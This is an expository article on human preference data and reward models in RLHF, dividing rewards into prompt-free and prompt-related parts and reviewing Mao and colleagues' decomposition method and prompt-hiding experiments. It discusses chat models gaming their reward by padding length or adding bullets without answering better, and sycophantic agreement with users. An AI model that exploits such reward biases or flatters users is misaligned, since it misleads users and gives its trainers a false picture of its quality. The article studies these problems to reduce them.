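# Universal and task-specific components of human preference data

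## What does preference data record, and what could be universal in it?

Preference data consists of judgments about which of several responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that shifts a language model towards the kinds of responses people choose. The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred one.

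A person may pick an answer because it serves the request better, but the same person may also like long answers, tidy lists or a confident tone whatever the request is. Such a taste would leave a component in the data that does not depend on the prompt, and a model in training could receive reward for matching it without answering any better. Even if this component exists, it may not account for most of the ways a model can game its training.

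RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and about tastes that are hard to quantify. Language models now supply some of the preference labels, and the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is not public.

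### How a preference pair comes about

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset as the result of three draws: a prompt, then a set of responses given that prompt, then a label given the prompt and responses. Each draw limits what the data can record.

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking implies a preference between every two responses in it, so one prompt produced between 6 and 36 preference pairs, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Other projects show two responses and a sliding scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce the answer to a win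 or loss before training. Lambert stresses that the chosen response only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

A dataset can only record a preference about something that varies among its responses. If annotators appear not to care about tone, that may be because the responses all had the same tone. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets that gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 different language models and differ in style, tone and willingness to answer at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with diverse values, so the responses differ in content while the style stays fairly constant.

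InstructGPT's labelers had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to infer the user's intent from the text alone. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or near-ties, and some may come from real differences in taste, but a single label per pair is not enough to tell these causes apart.

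### From pairs to a score

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one score, and it is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, whose classic use is to estimate the strength of players from match results. Writing r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

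P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The quantity inside the logistic function σ is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). For a single pair, this loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.13 at a gap of 2, so training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down.

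The analogy with sport is limited because a league table holds one number per player, and each player meets many opponents. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that a reward model has to score every combination of prompt and response with a single network. A given pair of responses also typically appears under only one prompt. As a result, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, the loss falls whenever the gap between the scores in each pair widens, which can happen even if the network ignores the prompts. A reward model could therefore end up less sensitive to the prompt than the people whose choices it imitates.

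### What the score does to a chat model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the chat model. The chat model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling selects answers in the same way, then fine-tunes the chat model on them.

Reinforcement learning changes the chat model's behavior more directly. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because the scores are only trustworthy for text that resembles the training data. With β as the weight of that penalty and π_ref as the starting model, the best attainable model is

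π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this equation so that developers can train a chat model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in the chat model's own probabilities. A taste for bullet points in the pairs can thus reach the chat model by either route.

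### Three parts of a reward

Any reward can be written as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = c(x) + u(y) + t(x, y).

Here c(x) is the general level of scores for a prompt, whichever response follows. The term u(y) is what a response earns under any prompt at all. The term t(x, y) is what it gains or loses by its fit with this particular prompt. Subtracting the reward of B from that of A gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [t(x, A) − t(x, B)].

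The level c(x) cancels. The difference in u is the prompt-free component of the reward gap, and the difference in t is its prompt-related component.

One user asks how many minutes a hard-boiled egg needs, and another asks for a full guide to boiling eggs. The two candidate responses are "About ten minutes" and a long bulleted guide that covers sizes, timings, cooling and peeling. Both responses are on topic for both requests. The scores below are invented, with one point of u for length and layout.

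| Request | Response | c(x) | u(y) | t(x, y) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fact | Short answer | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Quick fact | Long guide | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Full guide | Short answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Full guide | Long guide | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

When the user wants a guide, the long response leads by 2.5 and wins 92% of the time. When the user wants a number, which takes only three words to give, the short response leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of the time. Without the one-point bonus for length and layout, the appropriate response would lead by 1.5 in both cases and win 82% of the time. The bonus is the same for every prompt, so it is harmless when the user wants a long answer but removes most of the short response's lead when the user wants a number. If the bonus were two points, the long response would lead by 0.5 even for the user who wants a number.

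Reinforcement learning amplifies the effect. With β at 0.5, the prompt-free point multiplies the odds of the long guide over the short answer by e², about 7.4, under both requests. The level c(x) has no effect on training, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which Z(x) then divides out. Rafailov and colleagues state as lemmas that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model.

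The prompt-level term matters only when someone compares answers to different prompts. For example, a developer who kept the two highest scores in the table would keep both answers to the quick-fact request and neither answer to the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied this kind of selection on HelpSteer, a dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They adjusted each reward model score by subtracting the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change rankings within a prompt, and then kept the top 30% of the pool. This lowered the average helpfulness rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in their main analysis. The prompt-level term can evidently carry information about quality, but preference pairs cannot reveal it, and it is irrelevant to disagreements about which of two answers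 people prefer.

The equation alone does not determine how a score is divided between u and t. Moving a point from u(y) to t(x, y) under every prompt changes no score, so a separate rule is needed to define what counts as prompt-free. The table uses the rule that the fit terms cancel out across the two requests, and a different mix of requests would give a different split.

### Three senses of "universal"

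A preference captured by u(y) is universal in the sense that it is the same for every prompt. "Universal" has two other common senses, and a preference can easily be universal in this sense but not in those, or vice versa.

A preference can be the same across datasets and kinds of task (a shared preference), and it can also be the same across people. The usual Bradley–Terry setup assumes that people agree, because it fits one reward function to everybody and treats disagreement as chance. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person i a separate reward function r_i, so that P_i(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r_i(x, A) − r_i(x, B)). One can then test for universality across people by checking whether the different r_i reward the same feature in the same direction.

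The egg example separates two of the senses of "universal." If everyone wants a short answer to the quick question and a long answer to the request for a guide, their preference about length is universal across people but reverses when the prompt changes.

Real datasets contain other combinations. Movva and colleagues examined seven of them and found two features that consistently predict the preferred response: direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting in place of prose paragraphs. The preference for on-topic answers is shared across datasets but cannot be prompt-free, since whether a response is on topic depends on the request. A reader can recognize structured formatting without seeing the request, but not everyone prefers it. In Community Alignment, where the researchers could follow individual annotators, they estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs to lists.

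Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A reward model fitted to the Reddit data alone might learn a prompt-free preference for jokes, giving them a fixed bonus under every prompt, while one fitted to HH-RLHF alone might give them a fixed penalty.

Pooling preference data can hide this variation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that preferences shift with the task, the user's expertise, culture and situation, so people can want directness in one context and caution in another. Averaging over those contexts still gives a single number for directness, which may look like a universal preference while being wrong for most of them.

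### Two claims

The existence claim is that preference data, or the reward models fitted to it, contain a distinct component that does not depend on the prompt. Empirically, this means that a substantial part of the reward gap remains when the prompt changes. That is a stronger claim than the algebra above, which gives a u(y) for any reward, even if that u(y) is zero. It could be true of reward models and much less true of people, because the training procedure does little to make a network use the prompt.

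The concentration claim is that this component carries most exploitable biases. A bias is a reward for some feature beyond what a stated standard of quality or human judgment justifies. Which standard to use is a separate question. A bias is exploitable if a model can use it to raise its reward without giving better answers. The egg guide that gets an extra point for its bullets is a typical example, because a model can add bullets to raise its reward without better answering the question about minutes.

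Some of the universal component u(y) reflects quality rather than bias. OpenAI's labeler instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, reprinted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, list "Writing in clear language" as a mark of a helpful answer and "overly long or rambling answers" as a fault. A labeler who rewards clear prose under every prompt is doing what OpenAI asked. Accuracy is partly universal too, since a false statement about the boiling point of water is false whatever the user wanted to know.

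The quality of an answer is correlated with its surface features. People usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of detail. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* gives this as its leading example of a bias that comes from the training data. The original preference was reasonable, but a chat model can exploit the reward model's bias by writing longer answers that aren't more detailed.

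Several proposed remedies assume something close to the concentration claim. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of "strong prejudice", with length bias as their example, and design their training method to keep such gaps small. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the causes of a response into the intention behind the prompt and a remainder of context-free factors, which it calls "artifact". Both are sensible starting points for an engineer, but neither label is evidence that the exploitable biases are mostly in the prompt-free part.

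Sycophancy shows why the claim could fail. A sycophantic answer agrees with the user or flatters them at the expense of accuracy, and whether an answer agrees, like whether it is on topic, depends on what the user said. The same paragraph praising a tax cut can be sycophantic to a user who supports the cut and contradict one who opposes it. A reward for agreement would therefore be largely in t(x, y), and removing all of u(y) could leave that reward intact.

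## How can the part that ignores the prompt be defined and computed?

Separating the prompt-free component from the prompt-related one requires a rule that ordinary preference data doesn't provide. Mao and colleagues propose one, and the size of the prompt-free component it yields depends heavily on which prompts are used.

### Why ordinary data leaves the split open

Suppose a dataset contains the short egg answer and the long guide only once, under the request for a full guide, and the annotator preferred the guide. One reward model might score the guide 2.5 higher under every prompt, which puts the whole gap in u(y). Another might score it 2.5 higher when the user asks for a guide and score the two answers equally otherwise, which puts the gap in t(x, y). Both models have the same loss on this pair because the loss depends only on the gap under the recorded prompt. But when a user wants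 to know the number of minutes, the first model gives the guide a 92% chance of being the better answer, and the second gives it 50%. Unlike an error in c(x), which cancels, a wrong division between u and t can reverse the ranking of two answers when the prompt changes.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help if each new pair comes with its own prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) identifies the missing condition as positivity, a term from causal inference. Positivity requires every combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and often only one person has judged each combination that appears.

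Whole responses don't recur across prompts, but thousands of responses to thousands of different prompts share features such as a formal tone, so one can compare the effect of formality across prompts. For this to work, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar need the features to capture everything relevant to the reward, and every combination of features to appear in the data. The second requirement is often barely met. For example, questions about work rarely get informal answers. If annotators prefer the formal answers to those questions, it is hard to tell from the data whether they like formality in general or only in answers about work.

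They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for truthfulness and instruction following, to demonstrate the problem. They generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two ratings were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The experiment shows that a reward model can credit the wrong feature and still do well on test data that resembles its training data. It isn't a direct test of u against t, because both features are kinds of quality.

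Data could separate the prompt-free part of a preference from the rest if the same two responses appeared under prompts that favor different choices. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built such a dataset with GPT-4 Turbo for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). It has more than 20,000 entries, and each pair of responses appears with two contexts that reverse the preference. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context calls for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. Nine models picked the right response 49% to 52% of the time without the context, and 68% to 98.5% of the time with a one-sentence version of it. The highest score came from a model that Pitis and colleagues had trained on similar examples. Because they designed the contexts to decide the answer, these results show how well models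 can use a context, but not how much of an ordinary preference is prompt-free.

A trained reward model partly makes up for the lack of data because it can score a pair of responses under any prompt. Mao and colleagues use one to test whether reward gaps remain when they swap prompts. But these scores only show how the reward model behaves, and the annotators might have judged the new combinations differently.

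As with the egg table, even a complete set of scores can be split in more than one way. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) address the same problem in statistical models that combine the separate effects of two variables with an interaction between them. They require each interaction to average to zero over each of its variables, which makes the split unique once we specify how often each combination of values occurs. The same requirement for reward gaps would make the prompt-free gap the plain average of the gaps over prompts. Mao and colleagues arrive at a different kind of average.

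### Conditions on the two parts

For two responses A and B, write g(x) for the reward gap under prompt x. Mao and colleagues split it by addition:

g(x) = d + e(x).

Here d is the prompt-free gap and e(x) is the prompt-related gap. Mao and colleagues express the idea behind d with the question "If the prompt is unknown, which response does the reward model prefer?" To make this precise, they imagine drawing four random labels, each either A or B.

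| Label | Probability of picking A | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| W | σ(g(x)) | Full reward, prompt known |
| W̃ | Average of σ(g(x)) over prompts | Full reward, prompt unknown |
| Z | σ(e(x)) | Prompt-related gap only |
| Z̃ | σ(d) | Prompt-free gap only |

The conditions use mutual information, which measures how much one variable helps to predict another. Its formula is MI(Z; W) = H(Z) + H(W) − H(Z, W), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a label with two possible values, entropy peaks at one bit when both are equally likely, and it is zero when the label never varies. Mao and colleagues require

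MI(Z; W̃) = 0 and MI(Z̃; W̃) = MI(Z̃; W).

Under the first condition, the prompt-related label gives no information about which response the reward model favors when the prompt is unknown. The second condition requires that W, which depends on the prompt, be no more informative about Z̃ than W̃ is, so that the prompt-free label contains no prompt-specific information.

A useless split also meets both conditions. If d = −M and e(x) = g(x) + M for every pair, where M is a very large number, the two parts still add up to g(x). But as M grows, Z becomes A for every pair and Z̃ becomes B. Constant labels carry no information, so every mutual information term in the conditions goes to zero. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues look for the split that maximizes H(Z) subject to the two conditions.

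They prove two theorems about this problem. The first is that the second condition holds if the prompt-free reward depends only on the response. The proof compares the joint probabilities of the labels. For a given pair of responses, the probability that Z̃ and W both pick A is the average over prompts of σ(d) · σ(g(x)). Since d is the same for every prompt, this equals σ(d) times the average of σ(g(x)), which is the probability that Z̃ and W̃ both pick A. The other three combinations work the same way.

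By the second theorem, any reward with bounded scores has a split in which σ(e(x)) averages one half over prompts for every pair of responses, and this split solves the maximization problem. Because the average is one half for every pair, Z is a fair coin flip whatever the value of W̃, so it has the maximum entropy of one bit and gives no information about W̃.

The theorem doesn't rule out other solutions. Entropy and mutual information pool all the response pairs, so deviations in different pairs can cancel. Suppose two pairs are equally common and have the same average preference over prompts. Z could then average 0.6 for one pair and 0.4 for the other, satisfy every condition, and still have an entropy of one bit. Setting the average to one half for each pair is a sensible extra choice, but the information-theoretic conditions don't require it.

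### The rule of one half

The resulting definition is short. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

average over plausible prompts of σ(g(x) − d) = 1/2.

d works like a handicap. If A tends to beat B, subtracting d from A's score makes the two responses win equally often when averaged over prompts. Raising d always lowers the left-hand side, so there is exactly one solution, and a binary search can find it.

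Suppose the reward gaps are 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts, and all rewards lie between −2 and 2. Every gap must then lie between −4 and 4, so the search starts with that interval and tries its midpoint, d = 0. The average of σ(3), σ(1) and σ(−1) is 0.65, above one half, so d must be higher. The next midpoint is 2, where the average of σ(1), σ(−1) and σ(−3) is 0.35, so d must be lower. The third midpoint is 1, where the average of σ(2), σ(0) and σ(−2) is exactly 0.5.

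| Prompt | Reward gap | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −2 |

In the egg example, the gaps in favor of the long guide are 2.5 and −0.5. If the two requests are equally likely, the rule gives d = 1, which is the one point that length and layout add in the example.

The plain averages of the gaps would also be 1 in both cases. Mao and colleagues reject a simple average of rewards because a few extreme scores can dominate it. In their illustration, response A scores a million and response B scores 0 on 0.1% of prompts, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 on the rest. A's average reward is about 1,000 and B's is about 1, although B is better on 99.9% of prompts. The half rule gives a d of about −1, in favor of B, because σ can never exceed 1 however large the gap is. Mao and colleagues also object that a reward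 model may use a different scale of scores for each prompt. Averaging gaps instead of rewards removes differences in level between prompts, but not the problem of extreme values.

The rule resists extremes, but it computes a separate gap for each pair of responses, and those gaps may not add up. Suppose there are three equally likely prompts. A leads B by 4 under the first prompt and ties with it under the other two, while B leads C by 4 under the second prompt and ties with it under the other two. The prompt-free gap is 0.98 between A and B and 0.98 between B and C, but 3.02 between A and C. No single score u(y) for each response can reproduce all three gaps. Plain averages of the gaps, which are 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67, do add up.

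### Which prompts count

"Plausible prompts" are those that could have led to this pair of responses. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each prompt:

P(x | A, B) = P(x) · P(A, B | x) / P(A, B).

A program can sample prompts from the dataset and weight each one by how likely it is to produce responses A and B. If the developer's own language model wrote the responses independently, P(A, B | x) is the product of their probabilities given prompt x, which the model can compute token by token. The weights don't depend on the reward model, so the program only needs to compute them once per dataset.

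The weights can matter more than the scores. If the gaps stay at 3, 1 and −1 but the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, d rises from 1 to about 2.59, and the prompt-related gaps become 0.41, −1.59 and −3.59. The prompt-free share of the gap under the first prompt rises from 33% to 86%, although the reward model and the responses haven't changed.

As a shortcut for datasets with responses of unknown origin, Mao and colleagues give the recorded prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining 1 − p equally among the other sampled prompts. At p = 1, the half rule sets d equal to the whole gap, so even a reward for staying on topic counts as prompt-free. They defend this as a pessimistic estimate because no comparison with another prompt has shown that the preference depends on the request.

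Any p above one half limits the size of the recorded prompt's prompt-related gap, whatever the reward model outputs for the other prompts. At p = 0.8, the other prompts together contribute between 0 and 0.2 to the average, so σ(e(x)) for the recorded prompt must be between 0.375 and 0.625, and its gap can't be larger than about 0.51 in either direction.

Exact weights may have the same problem. A long guide to boiling eggs is far more probable after a question about eggs than after one about tax law. If only one prompt in the dataset is about eggs, that prompt could receive nearly all the weight, and nearly the whole gap would then count as prompt-free. Giving unrelated prompts more weight avoids this, but then d largely reflects how the reward model scores two irrelevant answers. An estimate of the prompt-free share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt weights.

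### Training with the prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use d to choose which pairs to train on. At each step they compute d for a batch of pairs, with the chosen response as A, and divide the values into a low and a high cluster. They smooth the boundary between the clusters over recent steps and update the reward model only on pairs whose d falls below it. They return the other pairs to the pool a limited number of times.

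A negative d means the prompt-free component favors the rejected response, so training on that pair works against the component. When d is high, the component already favors the chosen response, and further training could strengthen the component. The method doesn't subtract d from the reward. Mao and colleagues avoid using the prompt-related part directly as a score because they expect the split to be inexact.

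They first tested the method on two datasets with a planted problem, both based on SHP, a public preference dataset. In the length-biased set, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in 20%. For the adversarial set, they copied a random half of the pairs, added a length instruction to each prompt and reversed the label. The instruction asked for as short an answer as possible if the original choice was the longer response, and as long an answer as possible otherwise. The same two responses therefore appear under different prompts with opposite labels, an overlap that ordinary data lacks.

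The reward models started from a Llama language model with about one billion parameters. Mao and colleagues scored them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. Random guessing would score 50%, and the scores below are averages of three runs.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased data, ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
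| Length-biased data, with the method | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Adversarial data, ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| Adversarial data, with the method | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Original data only, ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

On the length-biased data, the gain of 5.2 points is large relative to the standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. During ordinary training, d grew quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others, as expected if the model increasingly favored length. The new method selected more of the pairs in which the shorter response had won, which partly rebalanced the dataset without using any information that length was the problem. Still, the average of 55.8 is not far above chance, and the hard chat score remained well below it.

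On the adversarial data, the method almost recovered the score of a model that never saw the reversed labels. (The four category scores average 51.3, slightly less than the reported 51.6.) Ordinary training produced a prompt-free preference for the responses the original annotators had rejected. Mao and colleagues say their method prioritized the original pairs, so part of the recovery may come from training less on the reversed ones. The prompt-related gaps turned positive for both groups, which suggests the model also learned to use the length instructions, but RewardBench doesn't test that directly.

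Larger models also improved. With 300,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Another method, RRM, which Liu and colleagues derived from a causal graph, reached 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

Mao and colleagues also used reward models trained on SHP to improve a chat model, and compared its answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, which reports both a raw and a length-adjusted win rate. With best-of-32 selection, the ordinary reward model led to a raw rate of 45.1% and an adjusted rate of 35.8%. The new method raised these to 48.3% and 44.7%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 9.3 to 3.6 points, so fewer of the wins appear to come from length. RRM shrank the gap about as much, to 3.8 points, with win rates of 44.9%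 and 41.1%, so weakening the reward for length doesn't require this particular decomposition. When the chat model instead trained on pairs that the reward models had selected, the adjusted win rate was 40.6% with the new method and 39.5% with RRM, a difference within the variation between runs.

### When a feature's value depends on the request

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the main limitation of their method. The decomposition always holds algebraically, because e(x) is whatever remains after subtracting d, but it is doubtful that d represents a fixed taste that shifts every comparison by the same amount.

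Conciseness is a good test case because a reader can judge it without seeing the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, and argue that the task's effect is rarely purely additive. Suppose annotators lower a response's reward by 0.2 times the squared distance between its conciseness and the ideal level, which is 8 for summaries and 3 for stories. If response A has a conciseness of 7 and response B has a conciseness of 4, A's reward is 3 higher than B's when the task is a summary and 3 lower when it is a story.

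If the two tasks are equally common, d is 0 and the whole preference is prompt-related. If 80% of the prompts ask for summaries, d is about 2.49 in favor of the concise response. This looks like a strong general preference for brevity, although the annotators only want the appropriate length for each task. In a dataset dominated by one kind of task, a high d is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Features can also multiply each other's effects. Mao and colleagues tested this with an artificial reward equal to a response's relative length times its fit with the prompt, with some noise in the fit. The fit was 1 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse one. A response with a relative length of 2 leads one with a relative length of 0.5 by 1.95 when it fits better and trails it by 0.3 when it fits worse. Without the length factor, these gaps would be 0.9 and −0.9, so length adds 1.05 in the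 first case and 0.6 in the second. If the prompts are equally likely, the half rule gives the average of these two length effects, 0.825, and the difference between them ends up in the prompt-related part.

When they ran their method on this reward, most pairs with a shorter chosen response still had relatively low values of d. This is enough to select training pairs that counteract a preference for longer responses, but not to calculate exactly how many points of a given gap come from length.

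*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates features that cause a person's preference from features that merely accompany it. It puts both length and sycophancy in the second group, even though recognizing sycophancy usually requires the prompt. The reward can depend only on the causal group, and an additional training step discourages the other group from carrying information about the reward. This method targets unwanted features more directly than d does, but it needs a way to tell which features are causal.

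*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which the data determine, up to certain ambiguities, the features that are statistically independent of a spurious feature. The result has one version that requires an observable proxy for the spurious feature and one that does not. These guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data were generated, much as the half rule depends on which prompts are chosen.

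Even if the value of d were correct, we could not infer the annotators' motives from it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who give limited attention to a comparison and partly fall back on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If the default is consistent, a Bradley–Terry model can fit it perfectly, and it becomes part of the estimated reward. Without further restrictions, different mixtures of reward, attention and defaults explain the same choices equally well. An annotator who finds lists useful and one who picks them when skimming could therefore produce the same prompt-free gap.

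## How much of a preference can be predicted without the prompt?

Researchers can look for a prompt-free component by hiding the prompt and measuring how well a model still predicts which response people chose. Failure would suggest that people have little general preference for length or layout. Success is harder to interpret because a response often reveals what the user asked for. Researchers have also given trained reward models the wrong prompt, which tests the models rather than the data.

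### A precedent from language inference

The same problem came up in natural language inference (NLI), the task of labeling whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to predict the label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, the largest, it was right 69% of the time, against 34% for the most common label.

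Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% on SNLI with a simple classifier based on words and two-word phrases. They traced its success to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The workers saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict a premise, they often negated it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" strongly signaled contradiction. Hypotheses that the premise neither supported nor contradicted tended to be longer, and many added a motive that the premise didn't mention.

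The workers could leave these clues because they knew the label before they wrote. In most preference datasets, annotators label existing responses. So if the responses alone predict the label, the signal has to come from the annotators' choices, although it may still reflect real quality. For example, a stronger chat model may have a recognizable style and also write better answers.

Text from language models has regularities of its own. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on NLI data written by three language models, and hypothesis-only classifiers again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different models has similar regularities.

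A model that sees the whole input may use all of it even when half is enough to predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models got 93% of the easy examples and 73% of the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested more directly whether models use the context. It took examples that a partial-input model had labeled correctly and edited the context so that a different label became correct. Models trained on the full input still used the context, and could override a strong clue in the other sentence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with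 Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such clues varies with the task and the dataset.

For preference data, it follows that predicting labels without prompts cannot tell us whether a reward model trained on those labels uses the prompt.

### Predicting choices from the responses

Movva and colleagues compared predictions with and without the prompt on their seven preference datasets. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarizes the text, and fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two embeddings. The results below use AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair won by response A above a random pair won by response B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

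| Input to the classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Responses only | 0.717 |
| Prompt and responses | 0.722 |
| Responses plus prompt–response interactions | 0.726 |

The order of the two responses was random, so the prompt alone could not predict whether A or B had won. It could help only by changing how much some feature of the responses counted, and the interaction terms allow for this. On average, they added less than 0.01 to the AUC. On HH-RLHF, they raised it from 0.647 to 0.674, an 18% increase in the improvement over chance, so the prompt seems to matter more in some datasets than in others.

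For comparison, a three-billion-parameter reward model that Movva and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 0.766. The responses-only classifier achieved about four-fifths of the reward model's improvement over chance. The remaining fifth doesn't measure the value of the prompt, because a fine-tuned reward model can also pick up details of the responses that a fixed embedding misses. Training the same reward model twice, once with the prompts left blank, would give a cleaner comparison.

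Before running these tests, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems. They expected the labels for these questions to depend mostly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. But judging correctness often requires the prompt. For example, you can't tell whether "x = 7" is right without seeing the equation. The results therefore apply to subjective conversations, and the prompt would probably matter more in an unfiltered dataset.

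A more basic difficulty is that responses leak their prompts. Movva and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their own result, with the example of an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". Anyone who reads that knows the destination and the budget. In general, the best possible prediction from the responses alone is

P(A preferred | A, B) = Σ P(x | A, B) · P(A preferred | x, A, B),

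where the sum runs over all prompts x. The weights P(x | A, B) are the same ones that Mao and colleagues use to define the prompt-free gap. If the responses make one prompt nearly certain, the sum reduces to the prediction for that prompt, and hiding it costs almost nothing.

In the egg example, if the two requests are equally common and length and layout earn no bonus, the appropriate response wins 82% of the time and there is no prompt-free component. A classifier that sees only the responses is right 50% of the time if they contain no hint of the request. If both responses open by repeating the request, the classifier can be right 82% of the time, even though the annotators still care only about fit. High accuracy without the prompt is therefore possible whether the prompt-free component is large or absent.

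Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found signs of such leakage in reward model scores. They replaced every prompt in a HelpSteer2 test set with one fixed instruction and scored the responses again. Responses written for the same original prompt still received similar scores. Across six reward models, differences between the original prompts accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation in scores. Human helpfulness ratings of those responses did not cluster by prompt. The text of a response evidently contains information about its prompt, such as the topic, that affects the score.

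They also tried to predict the raw scores from each response's embedding, some simple text features and a topic label. These inputs explained 7% to 35% of the variance. The rest could depend on the prompt or on qualities of the response that an embedding doesn't capture.

### What length alone predicts

If length predicts which response people choose, leakage is a poor explanation, because the difference between two word counts reveals very little about the request. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measured how well length predicts preferences in SHP, which infers them from Reddit votes, and in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

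Their measure is usable information, the amount by which an input improves the predictions of a particular kind of model. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model, T5-base, with the input present and another with the input blank. On examples outside the training set, the usable information is

average of log₂ p(label | input) − average of log₂ p(label | blank),

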